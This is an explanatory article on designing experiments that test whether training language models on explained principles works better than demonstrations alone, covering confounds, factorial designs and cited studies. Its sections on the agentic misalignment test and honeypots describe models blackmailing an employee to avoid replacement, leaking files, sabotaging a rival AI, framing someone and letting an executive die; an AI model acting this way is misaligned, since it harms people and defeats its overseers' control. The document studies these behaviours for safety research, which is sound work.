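# How to test whether explained principles train values better than examples do

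## What is being compared, and what would count as an effect of explanation?

A large language model is a program that writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is about the length of a short word. Companies train these models in stages. The early stages teach a model language and facts about the world, and the later ones shape its conduct, including what it refuses, how it treats users, and what it does when an instruction would hurt somebody. Developers shape conduct mainly with examples of an assistant behaving well. Some developers also add explanations of why the behaviour is good. Whether the explanations add anything to what the examples already teach has to be tested by experiment. This is hard to test because a training set with explanations usually differs from one without them in several other ways.

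Two developers made the question a practical one in 2026. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May it published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that the two together work best. The post calls this an "impression" in one place but later states more firmly that the model "must learn why that behavior makes sense". Anthropic has applied the methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

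OpenAI moved in a similar direction on 29 October, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five underlying values and dropped most of the detailed style rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn those values and will share results later. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

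### The stages of training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue any passage but doesn't yet behave consistently as an assistant. *Document training* continues this process on a smaller set of synthetic articles, memos and stories about the intended behaviour, written as ordinary text rather than conversations. Papers call this stage midtraining or synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) mix these documents half and half with ordinary pretraining text, which they describe as standard practice.

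*Demonstration fine-tuning* then trains the model on conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that has just been trained on documents has not yet learned the chat format, so researchers also put it through a general chat stage before testing it. For this stage, Kutasov and colleagues use a small set of transcripts on a broad range of topics, meant to teach the format without teaching any particular behavior. In a fair comparison, every model goes through the same chat stage.

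A *model spec*, or constitution, is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, with or without reasons. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is written mainly for people, not for the model, and does not specify exactly how training produces the behaviour. A spec can therefore contain many reasons that the model never trains on. The relevant text in an experiment is the text the model actually trains on.

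### One lesson in three forms

Suppose an assistant keeps the maintenance log for a hospital's dialysis machines. Staff did a safety check on Monday that was due on Friday. An inspector is coming tomorrow, and a supervisor asks the assistant to record the check as done on Friday. A developer could turn this case into training text in three ways.

| Form | Text that the model trains on |
|---|---|
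| The bare action | "I won't enter the check under Friday's date. I can record it under Monday and mark it as late." |
| The action with its reason | "I won't enter the check under Friday's date. The nurse who reads this log next week will use it to judge whether the machine is safe, and she would have no way of noticing that the date was false. I can record it under Monday and mark it as late." |
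| A document that states the principle | From a memo: "Assistants that keep records at our sites do not falsify them. People who were not in the room act on what a record tells them, and a false entry takes away their chance to object." |

The two responses share a *behavioural target*, the action that a training example teaches the model to take in a given situation. Here the target is to decline the false date and offer an honest late entry. The memo contains no request or response, and it could be placed before either kind of demonstration or used on its own.

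In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) give a usable definition of an explanation as language that links the situation, the agent's behaviour and the abstract structure of the task. Telling an agent that turning on the oven heats it up, ready for baking, qualifies, but telling it that the oven is silver does not, unless the colour matters to the task. By the same standard, a sentence about the year the hospital bought the dialysis machine would lengthen the response without explaining anything.

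### Why reasons might help, and why more rules might do as well

The argument for explanations starts from the fact that any set of examples fits more than one rule. The refusal in the dialysis case fits "never put false information in a record", but it also fits "never change a date", "never do what an inspector would object to" and "be wary of supervisors in a hurry". A model could have learned any of these rules and would produce the same response. Such examples are *ambiguous demonstrations*, in which rival motives lead to the same action, so the action does not reveal the motive. Telling the rules apart requires a *diagnostic scenario*, a test case in which rival motives lead to different actions. For example, the supervisor might be in no hurry, with no inspector coming, and the false entry might be a pressure reading. According to this argument, including the reason in the training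 text would have given the model grounds for settling on the intended rule.

Baines and colleagues distinguish this problem from a related one. Training may cover too few kinds of situation, and even within the situations it covers, the data may be consistent with more than one motive. OpenAI's account of its Model Spec from March acknowledges that no training process covers every case and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

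There is older evidence, from a different kind of learner, that language can settle this kind of ambiguity. Lampinen and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents to move around simulated rooms and pick the odd object out. In training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could succeed by using any of the three features. Some agents also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature, but the same choices earned reward with or without explanations. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature, while agents trained with them chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time.

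*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in language models. The researchers studied what a model learns from conversations in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Such a preference is equally consistent with a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. They wrote two specs, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small base model (Llama 3.1-8B), each on documents about one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the affordability model favoured cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the other model endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

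In a larger experiment by Baines and colleagues, models chose which ship to send on a trading run, and the demonstrations were consistent with both seeking profit and obeying a charter. When the two motives later conflicted, a model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and a model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

These results show that text can determine which lesson a model draws from ambiguous examples, but not that the text has to contain *reasons*. The charter is itself a set of seven clauses, and a cheese document containing only the statement "this assistant prefers affordable things" might have worked as well as one containing arguments for affordability.

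A rival hypothesis is that more numerous and more explicit rules work as well or better. Li and colleagues present the case for it, which is that detailed rules cover more cases and constrain more of the behaviour, while values may be too vague to guide a model in an unfamiliar setting. In its March account, OpenAI adds that a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full circumstances, so a specific policy makes its behaviour more predictable than case-by-case judgment would. OpenAI also argues that specific policies help a model that is not capable enough to derive the right behaviour from a principle, although it concedes that this need is shrinking.

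The two hypotheses predict different behavior in the dialysis log case. If the supervisor asks the assistant to round a pressure reading down, a rule about dates doesn't cover the request, but the reason about the nurse still applies. But suppose the supervisor replies that the log is going straight to an archive where nobody will read it, and that a late entry would close the ward for a day. A model that has learned only the reason could conclude that the false entry is justified, which would be harder for a model with a flat rule against false dates. Both hypotheses are reasonable, and both could be true. When Li and colleagues compared specs, adding explanations and adding subrules each improved on bare rules.

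### The quantity to measure

Call the training runs whose data state reasons the *Explained arm*, and the runs whose data show the same behaviour without reasons the *Bare arm*. For each arm, let *R* be the share of new scenarios in which its models take the intended action, averaged over several runs. The effect of explanation is then:

*Effect* = *R*(Explained) − *R*(Bare), where both arms demonstrate the same actions and differ only in whether the data give reasons.

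If models in the Explained arm act as intended in 74% of new scenarios and models in the Bare arm do so in 66%, the effect is 8 percentage points. Researchers repeat each run with new *seeds*, the random starting points of training, to see how much results vary by chance. An 8-point effect is weak evidence if two runs of the same arm can differ by 10 points. Many studies instead report the rate of *bad* behaviour, so a benefit appears as a negative number.

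The restriction to new scenarios matters because demonstrations alone may teach a model all there is to learn about cases like the training examples. Baines and colleagues found that models with and without the charter documents both scored the maximum on following the demonstrated clauses. A comparison on those clauses alone would have shown no effect, whatever the documents had taught. The word "action" matters too, because a model that argues for honest records and then enters Friday's date has failed.

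The size of the effect also depends on the model, the number of demonstrations and the set of test scenarios, so it has no single true value.

### Two factors, four groups

Comparing the two arms cannot show whether explanations work by themselves or only alongside examples. To find out, an experimenter needs four groups of models, one for each combination of explanations (yes or no) and examples (yes or no). The percentages here are invented and give the share of new scenarios in which each group acts as intended.

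| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 30% | 50% |
| Explanations | 40% | 80% |

Among models with demonstrations, explanations add 30 points (80 − 50). Among models without, they add 10 (40 − 30). The difference between those two gains is the *interaction*:

*Interaction* = (both − demonstrations only) − (explanations only − neither) = 30 − 10 = 20 points.

A positive interaction means that explanations help more when the model also sees examples of the behaviour, as one would expect if reasons help a model interpret examples. An interaction of zero means that explanations add the same amount with or without examples. A negative interaction suggests that explanations and examples teach partly the same thing, so each adds less when the model already has the other.

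Li and colleagues ran a design like this on two Qwen models, using a test of harmful behaviour described at the end of this section. Documents and demonstrations together cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither alone reduced it nearly as much, and the researchers call the two complementary. They may well be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the two did not interact. In Qwen2.5-32B, two independent falls of about 31 points each would account for the total fall of 63 points, and each alone would still have left a rate of about 37%.

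Whether documents and demonstrations interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose that documents halve the rate of harmful behaviour and demonstrations halve it again, from 68% to 34% to 17%. There is no interaction in ratios, because each ingredient halves the rate with or without the other, but there is one in percentage points, because the ingredient added second lowers the rate by only 17 points when it would have lowered it by 34 alone. An experimenter should therefore pick the scale before seeing the results.

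### Three contrasts that are easy to run together

Studies of explanation put the reasons in different places, and a finding about one place does not automatically carry over to another.

Some studies put the reasons inside the responses, as in the second row of the dialysis table. Kutasov and colleagues did this with honeypots, which are constructed scenarios that offer the model a tempting unethical way to reach its goal. They found that training on refusals with ethical reasoning reduced misconduct much more than training on plainer refusals. The reasoning was in the text a user sees, since the training data had the model's separate thinking mode switched off. A model trained on such responses may also learn to write out its reasons before it acts, so any gain could come from that habit during the test rather than from a value the model now holds. These studies also can't use the full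 four-group design, because a reason inside a response cannot appear without the response.

Other studies, such as the cheese experiment, add documents before identical demonstrations. A major strength of this design is that both arms use the same conversations, so the demonstrated conduct can't differ at that stage. But the documents may describe an assistant doing the right thing as well as explain why, in which case they contain demonstrations too.

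Another comparison is between a spec that only states rules and one that also explains the values behind the same rules. Li and colleagues built their specs around five shared rules. Here both arms get documents and demonstrations, so this is the most direct test of whether explaining rules works better than only stating them. It doesn't test whether the documents themselves help.

Four things can make any of these comparisons misleading. The explained data may also demonstrate better conduct, such as a refusal that offers a more useful alternative. The explanations add text and therefore training computation, which might help whatever the text contains. The test scenarios may be so close to the training data, or so widely published, that a model can pass them without using a principle. Finally, the Explained arm may be better at interpreting complicated situations, or at reciting the approved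 view, without being more inclined to act on the value.

### The agentic misalignment test

Several of the studies measure behaviour with scenarios that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic released in June 2025. *Agentic misalignment* is their name for cases in which a model, working as an agent with tools, takes a harmful action to preserve itself or protect its goal.

The test gives the model a job at a fictional company, with access to the company's email. In the emails, the model finds a threat and an opportunity. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of agents that cover up crimes, describes two kinds of threat: another AI system with different goals is about to replace the model, or the company is changing its strategic direction. In the best-known version, the opportunity is that the employee in charge of shutting the model down is having an affair, which the model can threaten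 to expose. Other versions let the model leak confidential files or put an employee in danger. In the most extreme one, which Lynch and colleagues themselves call "highly improbable", an executive is trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the model can let him die by not reporting the emergency. The *misalignment rate* is the share of runs in which the model takes the harmful course.

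The test suits the question of explanation because it differs greatly from ordinary demonstrations. Li and colleagues trained on short, single-exchange conversations. Their test involves long documents and tools, and the model has to find the opportunity to do wrong on its own, since nobody asks it to. To behave well, the model must also accept its own replacement. A model that passes after such training has applied something it learned in a very different setting.

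Rates from different studies are not directly comparable, however. Kutasov and colleagues average three honeypots (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime), while Li and colleagues average their own selection of scenarios. Small details of the set-up also affect the rates. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

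The scenarios have also been public since mid-2025, and they are getting easier. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reran two of them. In one, every model clearly refused to pass the company's files to a competitor. In the other, which tests blackmail, most runs ended in a refusal or hit the length limit partway through one. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios. If the Bare arm already refuses every time, explanations can't show a benefit. Kutasov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining finished before Anthropic published the test.

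## How can two training sets teach the same behaviour and differ only in the reasons?

Matching the demonstrated actions across the two arms is hard because a response that gives a reason is usually also longer, warmer or more careful than one that doesn't. There are four main ways to match the actions, and the table applies each to the dialysis log.

| Method | Explained arm | Bare arm |
|---|---|---|
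| Filter both sets to the same action | Any response that declines the false date, from a model told to think about honesty | Any response that declines the false date, from a model with no such instruction |
| Edit a fixed response | The refusal with the sentence about the nurse added | The same refusal without that sentence |
| Change only the stated context | The system prompt mentions that nurses rely on the log; the response is the bare refusal | The system prompt describes the log's layout; the response is the same bare refusal |
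| Vary earlier documents | Memos explaining why records must be true, then the bare refusal | Memos without that explanation, then the same bare refusal |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before a conversation. The methods lower in the table keep more of the demonstration the same, but they put the reason further from the action it explains.

### Filtering both sets to the same action

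Filtering is the easiest method. The experimenter generates responses in two ways and discards every response in which the assistant did the wrong thing. Kutasov and colleagues used filtering in the experiments behind their claim that reasons matter more than actions.

The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the honeypots in their test, such as one in which the assistant could sabotage a rival AI's work. They sampled responses and used a language model to discard any in which the assistant gave in to the temptation. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or some 30 million tokens. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them cut its average misalignment rate on the three test honeypots from 22% to 15%, a small change given that every transcript showed the assistant declining a very similar temptation. Filtering instead by the scores of the preference model that Anthropic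 used in reinforcement learning reduced misalignment even less.

They then generated the responses with a short passage about values added to the system prompt, and removed the passage before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without it. They applied the same filter for the action. Six of the passages dealt with one theme each: deference to humans, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty, and what to do about unjust rules. A seventh combined these themes and worked best, cutting the misalignment rate to about 3%. With roughly 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%.

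Both training sets contain only transcripts in which the assistant left the honeypot alone, so a difference in that behaviour can't explain the gap between 15% and 3%. But the values passage produced entirely new responses, which differed in more than their reasons. The combined passage prescribes conduct as well as an outlook. It describes an assistant that objects openly to a rule it finds unjust, argues for changing it, and leaves the final decision to humans. In one published excerpt, an assistant tempted to alter performance data notes that this would be falsification. It then plans to finish its urgent task, document the situation, object to the criteria behind the decision and look for proper channels. A response that only leaves the data alone demonstrates none of these other actions. The assistant in the excerpt also considers more options, and its response may simply be better.

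The plainer set also contains reasons. In an excerpt generated without any values passage, an assistant that manages boat repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. So the experiment compares thinner reasoning with fuller ethical reasoning that is accompanied by more constructive conduct. It is good evidence that the content of a refusal matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that the reasons are what matters.

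Filtering can also change which scenarios are in each set. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2,000 of 10,000 scenarios without a values passage, and in 300 with one. The filter then removes the 2,000 most tempting scenarios from the plain set, but at least 1,700 of them stay in the set generated with the passage. The model trained on plain responses would get less practice with the hardest cases.

Kutasov and colleagues cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, repeated some of their measurements, and got similar results. This rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that one set had more examples. The sets could still differ in transcript length, scenarios, tone, quality, and what the assistant does besides declining, such as reporting the problem or offering an alternative. A stricter filter would keep a scenario only if both versions of the response pass, and would make each of these additional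 actions equally common in both sets.

### When there is no single action to match

The most efficient dataset that Kutasov and colleagues found consists of conversations in which a user asks the assistant for advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the honeypot score as much as 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts did.

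The conversations came from a pipeline with six steps:

1. Split Anthropic's constitution for Claude into sections.
2. Generate a scenario for each section in which a user has a difficult problem with fairly high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt.
5. Sample a response with a system prompt that encourages agreement with the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the response with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

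The researchers then left out individual steps and retrained. The full pipeline gave a misalignment rate of about 1%. Without prompt rewriting the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without response rewriting it was 19%, barely better than the original model's 22%.

This comparison is fairer than the one between honeypot datasets, because the same procedure wrote the prompts for both versions. It also makes the effect of reasons harder to judge. The responses that scored 19% already came from a model with a passage about the constitution in its system prompt. In the honeypot data, a passage about values was enough to bring the rate down to 3%, but in the advice data a similar passage had almost no effect until a second pass rewrote the response. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have supplied better advice, more caution or fewer stock phrases,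 and the ablation cannot separate these.

A transcript the researchers picked at random shows why matching is difficult here. The security architect of a regional power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human authorisation, since attacks now move faster than the analysts. Claude declines to name a threshold because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests allowing immediate automated action where the effects are small and reversible, asks what went wrong in an earlier automated outage, and proposes working through last week's attack under different thresholds. An experimenter who wanted a version without the reasons would have to decide which of these sentences are reasons and which are advice. Both training sets would also need the same full list of recommendations, because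 that list is the behaviour being taught.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader test, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, on Claude Sonnet 4 and on models trained with the advice data, about 30 million tokens of honeypots, or about 85 million. The advice model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. This is evidence that it learned something more general than how to pass honeypots. But the two kinds of data differ in their prompts as well as their responses. In the advice data the user faces the dilemma, while in the honeypot data the assistant does, and the advice prompts were written to cover the constitution section by section. The researchers also emphasise how different the advice conversations are from the test. A wider range of situations could produce the broader improvement even if the responses contained no reasons.

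### Editing reasons into or out of a fixed response

The natural way to settle these questions is to change only the reason in a response. In the dialysis case, the experimenter would keep the refusal and the offer of a late entry word for word, and add or delete the sentence about the nurse. Both arms would then have the same prompt and action, and nearly the same tone.

Baines and colleagues did something close to this in their trading-ship experiment, although it wasn't their main interest. Each of their demonstrations was a single line naming the crew that gets the job, and they made new versions by adding text around that line. In the neutral version, the assistant only identified itself as an AI dispatch clerk, while in the other it added a remark tying the decision to the charter, for example that it had preserved the charter's order of precedence. They found that none of these changes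 had a strong effect on how a 12-billion-parameter model generalised after training on charter documents. The remark names a motive but doesn't explain why the charter deserves to be followed, so this tests a very thin reason. The design is sound, though, and someone could repeat it with full explanations.

Cutting the reasons out of a response may leave a "therefore" that follows from nothing, and reasons added afterwards may read like an insertion. There is also evidence that the origin of a text matters even when the behaviour in it is the same. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers. One version of the model trained on wrong answers that GPT-4.1 itself had written, and another on wrong answers to the same 6,000 questions by a different model,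 Qwen3-32B. On unrelated questions under the same system prompt, the first version gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. If the Explained arm consists of a model's own writing and the Bare arm consists of heavily edited text, a difference of this size could appear even if the explanations had no effect.

The remedy is to edit both versions the same amount. One could make half of the pairs by deleting the reasons from a response that has them and the other half by adding reasons to a response that lacks them, then have the same model smooth the wording of every response. A judge should then confirm that both responses in each pair still recommend the same things. Placing the reason after the action, as in the dialysis refusal, also helps. A model that states its decision first can't use the written reason to reach it, so a benefit would be less likely to come from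 a new habit of reasoning in writing.

### Changing only the stated context

Another option is to keep the responses the same and put the reason in the prompt. The best-known example comes from Betley and colleagues' 2025 work on *emergent misalignment*, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code.

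The "educational" control uses the same insecure code and changes only the user's message. The user now asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose explains the code without implying bad intentions.

Dubiński and colleagues retested this finding with seven training runs of GPT-4.1. On the standard questions, the educational models gave almost no misaligned answers, as before. But when they reworded these questions to resemble the training prompts, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under either wording, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, where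 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

The educational control shows that the same response can teach very different lessons in different contexts. It is a weaker model for testing explanations, because the stated purpose changes the action itself. Slipping a flaw into someone's program is sabotage, while writing a flawed example for a teacher who asked for one is ordinary help. A fair test of explanation needs context that changes why an action is right but leaves the action the same. In the dialysis case, the context could add that nurses rely on the log, but not that the log is a dummy for staff training, because then a wrong date would no longer deceive anyone.

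Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account of why the educational context works. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they added a single line to the system prompt of every training example, left the responses unchanged, and removed the line for testing. Models trained on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed far less general misalignment afterwards. So a declaration of malice had a similar effect to a legitimate purpose, although the two give opposite justifications for the code. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a line makes the responses less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. They conclude that the educational context also works as a kind of inoculation.

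The content of the line mattered. A line that mentioned subtle errors in the code protected the model, but a very similar line without that mention did not.

If this account is right, putting reasons in the prompt could backfire. Suppose the system prompt tells the assistant to care about the nurses who read the log. Declining the false date is then what one would expect, and the model may learn little about how to act without that instruction. A result from Kutasov and colleagues is consistent with this. During training, they placed a passage describing an assistant that stops at nothing to reach its goals before well-behaved responses. This reduced misalignment further, even though the responses showed the same good conduct and the prompt contained reasons *against* it. An experimenter who moves explanations into the prompt and finds no benefit has therefore not shown that explanations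 are useless, since the placement may have cancelled their effect.

### Keeping the demonstrations identical and varying earlier documents

Document training avoids many of these difficulties. In the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, the affordability model and the pro-American model trained on the same conversations, so differences in the tone or quality of the demonstrations can't explain why the models later applied different values. Li and colleagues averaged their results over four training runs.

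However, the experiment compares two explanations with each other, rather than an explanation with none. This comparison alone also doesn't show how much the cheese conversations contributed, because documents about an assistant with pro-American values could make a model more pro-American without them. To check this, Li and colleagues included models that read the documents and had general chat training but never saw the cheese conversations. These models generalised less well than models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

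Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the available data and code allowed, and got less consistent results. They calculated the interaction between documents and cheese conversations for each model and each value. Of the twelve interactions, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, the interaction was +0.16 with the American documents and −0.04 with the affordability documents. In three of the six models, the American documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them. These are single runs, so some of the variation is probably chance. Still, they suggest that a good part of the original effect came directly from the documents, and that there is weaker evidence than the original result implies that reasons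 guide how models interpret examples.

### The Dispatch setting

Dispatch, a trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, is a more controlled version of the same idea. In an invented world of sea traders, an AI clerk assigns each trading run to one of several crews, using either a profit rule or a Charter. The profit rule gives the run to the crew with the lowest total quote. The Charter, which doesn't mention cost, first rules out any crew that has a skill level below the run's difficulty, has already done three runs this week, or lacks a required specialty. It then gives priority to the remaining crew with the fewest runs this year, with further tie-breakers if needed.

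In one of the training examples, a run to Foxglove Pier needs three sailors for five days. It has difficulty 4 and requires skill in tide timing, which all five crews have. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilise, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for the specialty, which comes to 40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405. The same calculation for the other crews gives the following totals:

| Crew | Skill | Total quote in coins |
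|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the cheapest crew and the only one skilled enough, so it is the right choice under both rules. The user asks for the ledger entry with no explanation, and the assistant replies with one line assigning the run to Kest. The demonstration doesn't show which rule the clerk used. The training set contains 8,192 examples like this.

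The example would become a diagnostic scenario if Kest charged 400 coins to mobilise instead of 40, which would bring its total to 765. The job would still go to Kest under the Charter, but it would go to Uvara under the profit rule. Kest would cost one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew, which is about the average difference in the actual test.

Before the demonstrations, one model read documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another read documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a control model read only ordinary text. For the largest model in the study, GLM-4.5-Air, the choices in scenarios where the two rules disagree were:

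| Documents before the ambiguous demonstrations | Chose the Charter's crew | Chose the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 7% |
| Ordinary text only (control) | 37% | 55% |
| About profit | 5% | 92% |

Comparison with the control row shows that the Charter documents changed the model's choices more than the profit documents did, even though the final figures of 90% and 92% are similar. The Charter documents raised the choice of the Charter's crew by 53 percentage points. The profit documents raised the choice of the cheapest crew by 37, because the control model already leaned towards that crew.

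Each row describes 3,000 decisions by one trained model. Baines and colleagues also trained four controls of Gemma 3 27B, which differed only in how much ordinary text they were trained on. After the ambiguous demonstrations, these controls chose the Charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time. A gap of 53 points is much larger than that 17-point spread, but a gap of 10 points could be ordinary variation between models. The effect also depended on model size. With 50 million tokens of documents, the Charter raised the rate from 22% to 65% in a 12-billion-parameter model but made no real difference in a 4-billion-parameter one.

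A planning model first chose a title, an audience and a short summary for each document. It was given only a 52-word description of the background, which included neither rule. A writing model then wrote every planned document twice, once for the Charter and once for profit. The two collections therefore cover the same kinds of memo, logbook and newspaper article, and the planner could not have given one of them more inspiring topics. A judge model then rejected roughly a fifth of the documents, so some were left without a matching version. The collections also differ unavoidably because the Charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice, while the profit rule has only one aim.

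The researchers had to correct two faults. In an early version, the Charter didn't always determine which crew to choose, and models then picked the cheapest of the remaining crews, which mixed the two motives. Models also already had leanings, so the researchers adjusted the range of prices until the control model chose about evenly.

Like the cheese experiment, Dispatch compares one motive with another. The same method could compare an Explained arm with a Bare arm. A blind planner would propose the documents, and a writer would produce each one twice, once stating the Charter's clauses and once also saying why traders adopted them. Two problems would remain. Both sets of documents would contain examples, because they describe clerks at work, and the comparison would need to control for the extra tokens in the version with reasons.

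### Auditing the two sets for unintended differences

However an experimenter builds the two arms, the finished data need checking before training. The prompts are the easiest place to start, and a few lines of code would catch a mismatch. Dubiński and colleagues describe the secure-code control from the emergent misalignment research as secure answers to the *same* user prompts as the insecure set. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that compiled 49 such datasets, reports that the two sets share less than 5% of their prompts. The benchmark's controls for the other twelve datasets in its main experiments have closely matched prompts.

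Differences in the responses are harder to see, because each response may look fine on its own. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on conversations that displayed good traits. To teach the model when to take initiative, the team included examples in which it asks for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

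The team responded with a procedure in three passes:

1. **Scan.** Give a language model several batches of transcripts and ask it to list the recurring patterns of structure, rhetoric and behaviour in each batch.
2. **Cluster.** Merge the duplicates and keep only the patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** Turn each remaining pattern into an automatic grader and count how often it occurs in a larger sample, with a loose and a strict definition.

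Google DeepMind used this method on one dataset at a time, but it adapts easily to a comparison. The experimenter would scan both arms, pool the patterns into a single list and count every pattern in both. If 60% of the Explained responses offer to draft a message to the supervisor and only 25% of the Bare responses do, the arms demonstrate different behaviour, and the experimenter can rebalance or rewrite them before training. The experimenter would also count how often the situation calls for the target action. If every supervisor in the data asks for a false entry, both models may learn to refuse supervisors in general, and the experiment would then compare two models that had learned the wrong lesson.

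An imbalance doesn't always affect the result. Google DeepMind found two patterns that each appeared in more than a fifth of its data: opening with sympathy for the user's feelings, and opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise. The team removed the examples containing one pattern or the other and retrained. Verdict openings fell from 52% to 41% of the model's responses, and sympathetic openings from 26% to 20%. But the retrained models scored about the same as the model trained on everything when tested on whether they would endorse a user's delusions, even though the team had suspected that sympathetic openings made the model do worse on that test. Experimenters can find differences by counting patterns, but they have to retrain without a pattern to learn whether it affects the outcome.

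The scan will also miss anything that a language model doesn't notice or can't name. A model can pick up hidden traits from the model that generated its training data, an effect called subliminal learning, which Tan and colleagues also studied. This is a particular concern when only one arm's responses come from a model given a values prompt, as in the honeypot experiments. Generating both arms' responses with the same model and instructions, then adding or removing the reasons, reduces the risk.

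A blind test can check whether the two sets differ only in the reasons. The experimenter deletes the reasons from a sample of Explained responses, mixes these with Bare responses to the same prompts, and asks a judge which set each one came from. If the judge does clearly better than chance, the sets still differ in some other way.

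## How can the extra text and computation be controlled?

Even when both arms demonstrate the same actions, the reasons give the Explained arm more tokens to train on. It may also take more *gradient steps*, the small adjustments to a model's internal numbers that make up training. Producing the reasons also takes effort, usually from a capable model that drafts and redrafts them. A model that has learned to give reasons also tends to write longer answers during the test, which gives it more room to work out what to do. Any of these differences could improve behaviour even if the model learned nothing from the reasons themselves. An experimenter can't equalise all of them at once, because matching the arms on one usually unbalances another.

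### Four ways to match one dataset

Suppose a training set has 8,000 items like the dialysis case. A Bare response averages 400 tokens, and an Explained response averages 1,000 because it adds 600 tokens of reasons. In both, about 100 tokens carry the action itself, which is to decline the false date and offer a late entry. The other 300 tokens of the Bare response are ordinary content, such as a draft of the late entry. If the model takes one gradient step for every 80 responses, the experimenter could compare the Explained arm with any of four alternatives:

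| Training set | Responses | Tokens trained on | Gradient steps | Tokens on the action | Share on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 8,000 | 8.0 million | 100 | 0.8 million | 10% |
| Bare, same items | 8,000 | 3.2 million | 100 | 0.8 million | 25% |
| Bare, more items | 20,000 | 8.0 million | 250 | 2.0 million | 25% |
| Bare, repeated passes | 8,000, seen 2.5 times | 8.0 million | 250 | 2.0 million | 25% |
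| Bare plus placebo text | 8,000 | 8.0 million | 100 | 0.8 million | 10% |

Matching by items keeps the situations and the number of steps the same, but the Explained arm trains on two and a half times as much text. Kutasov and colleagues matched by items when they cut their honeypot datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

Adding Bare items until both arms have the same number of tokens reverses the imbalance, because the Bare arm then sees 12,000 additional situations and gets far more practice at the action. If the Explained arm still does better, neither the amount of text nor the number of examples can explain the result. If it does worse, the reasons may still have helped, but less than the same number of tokens of new examples.

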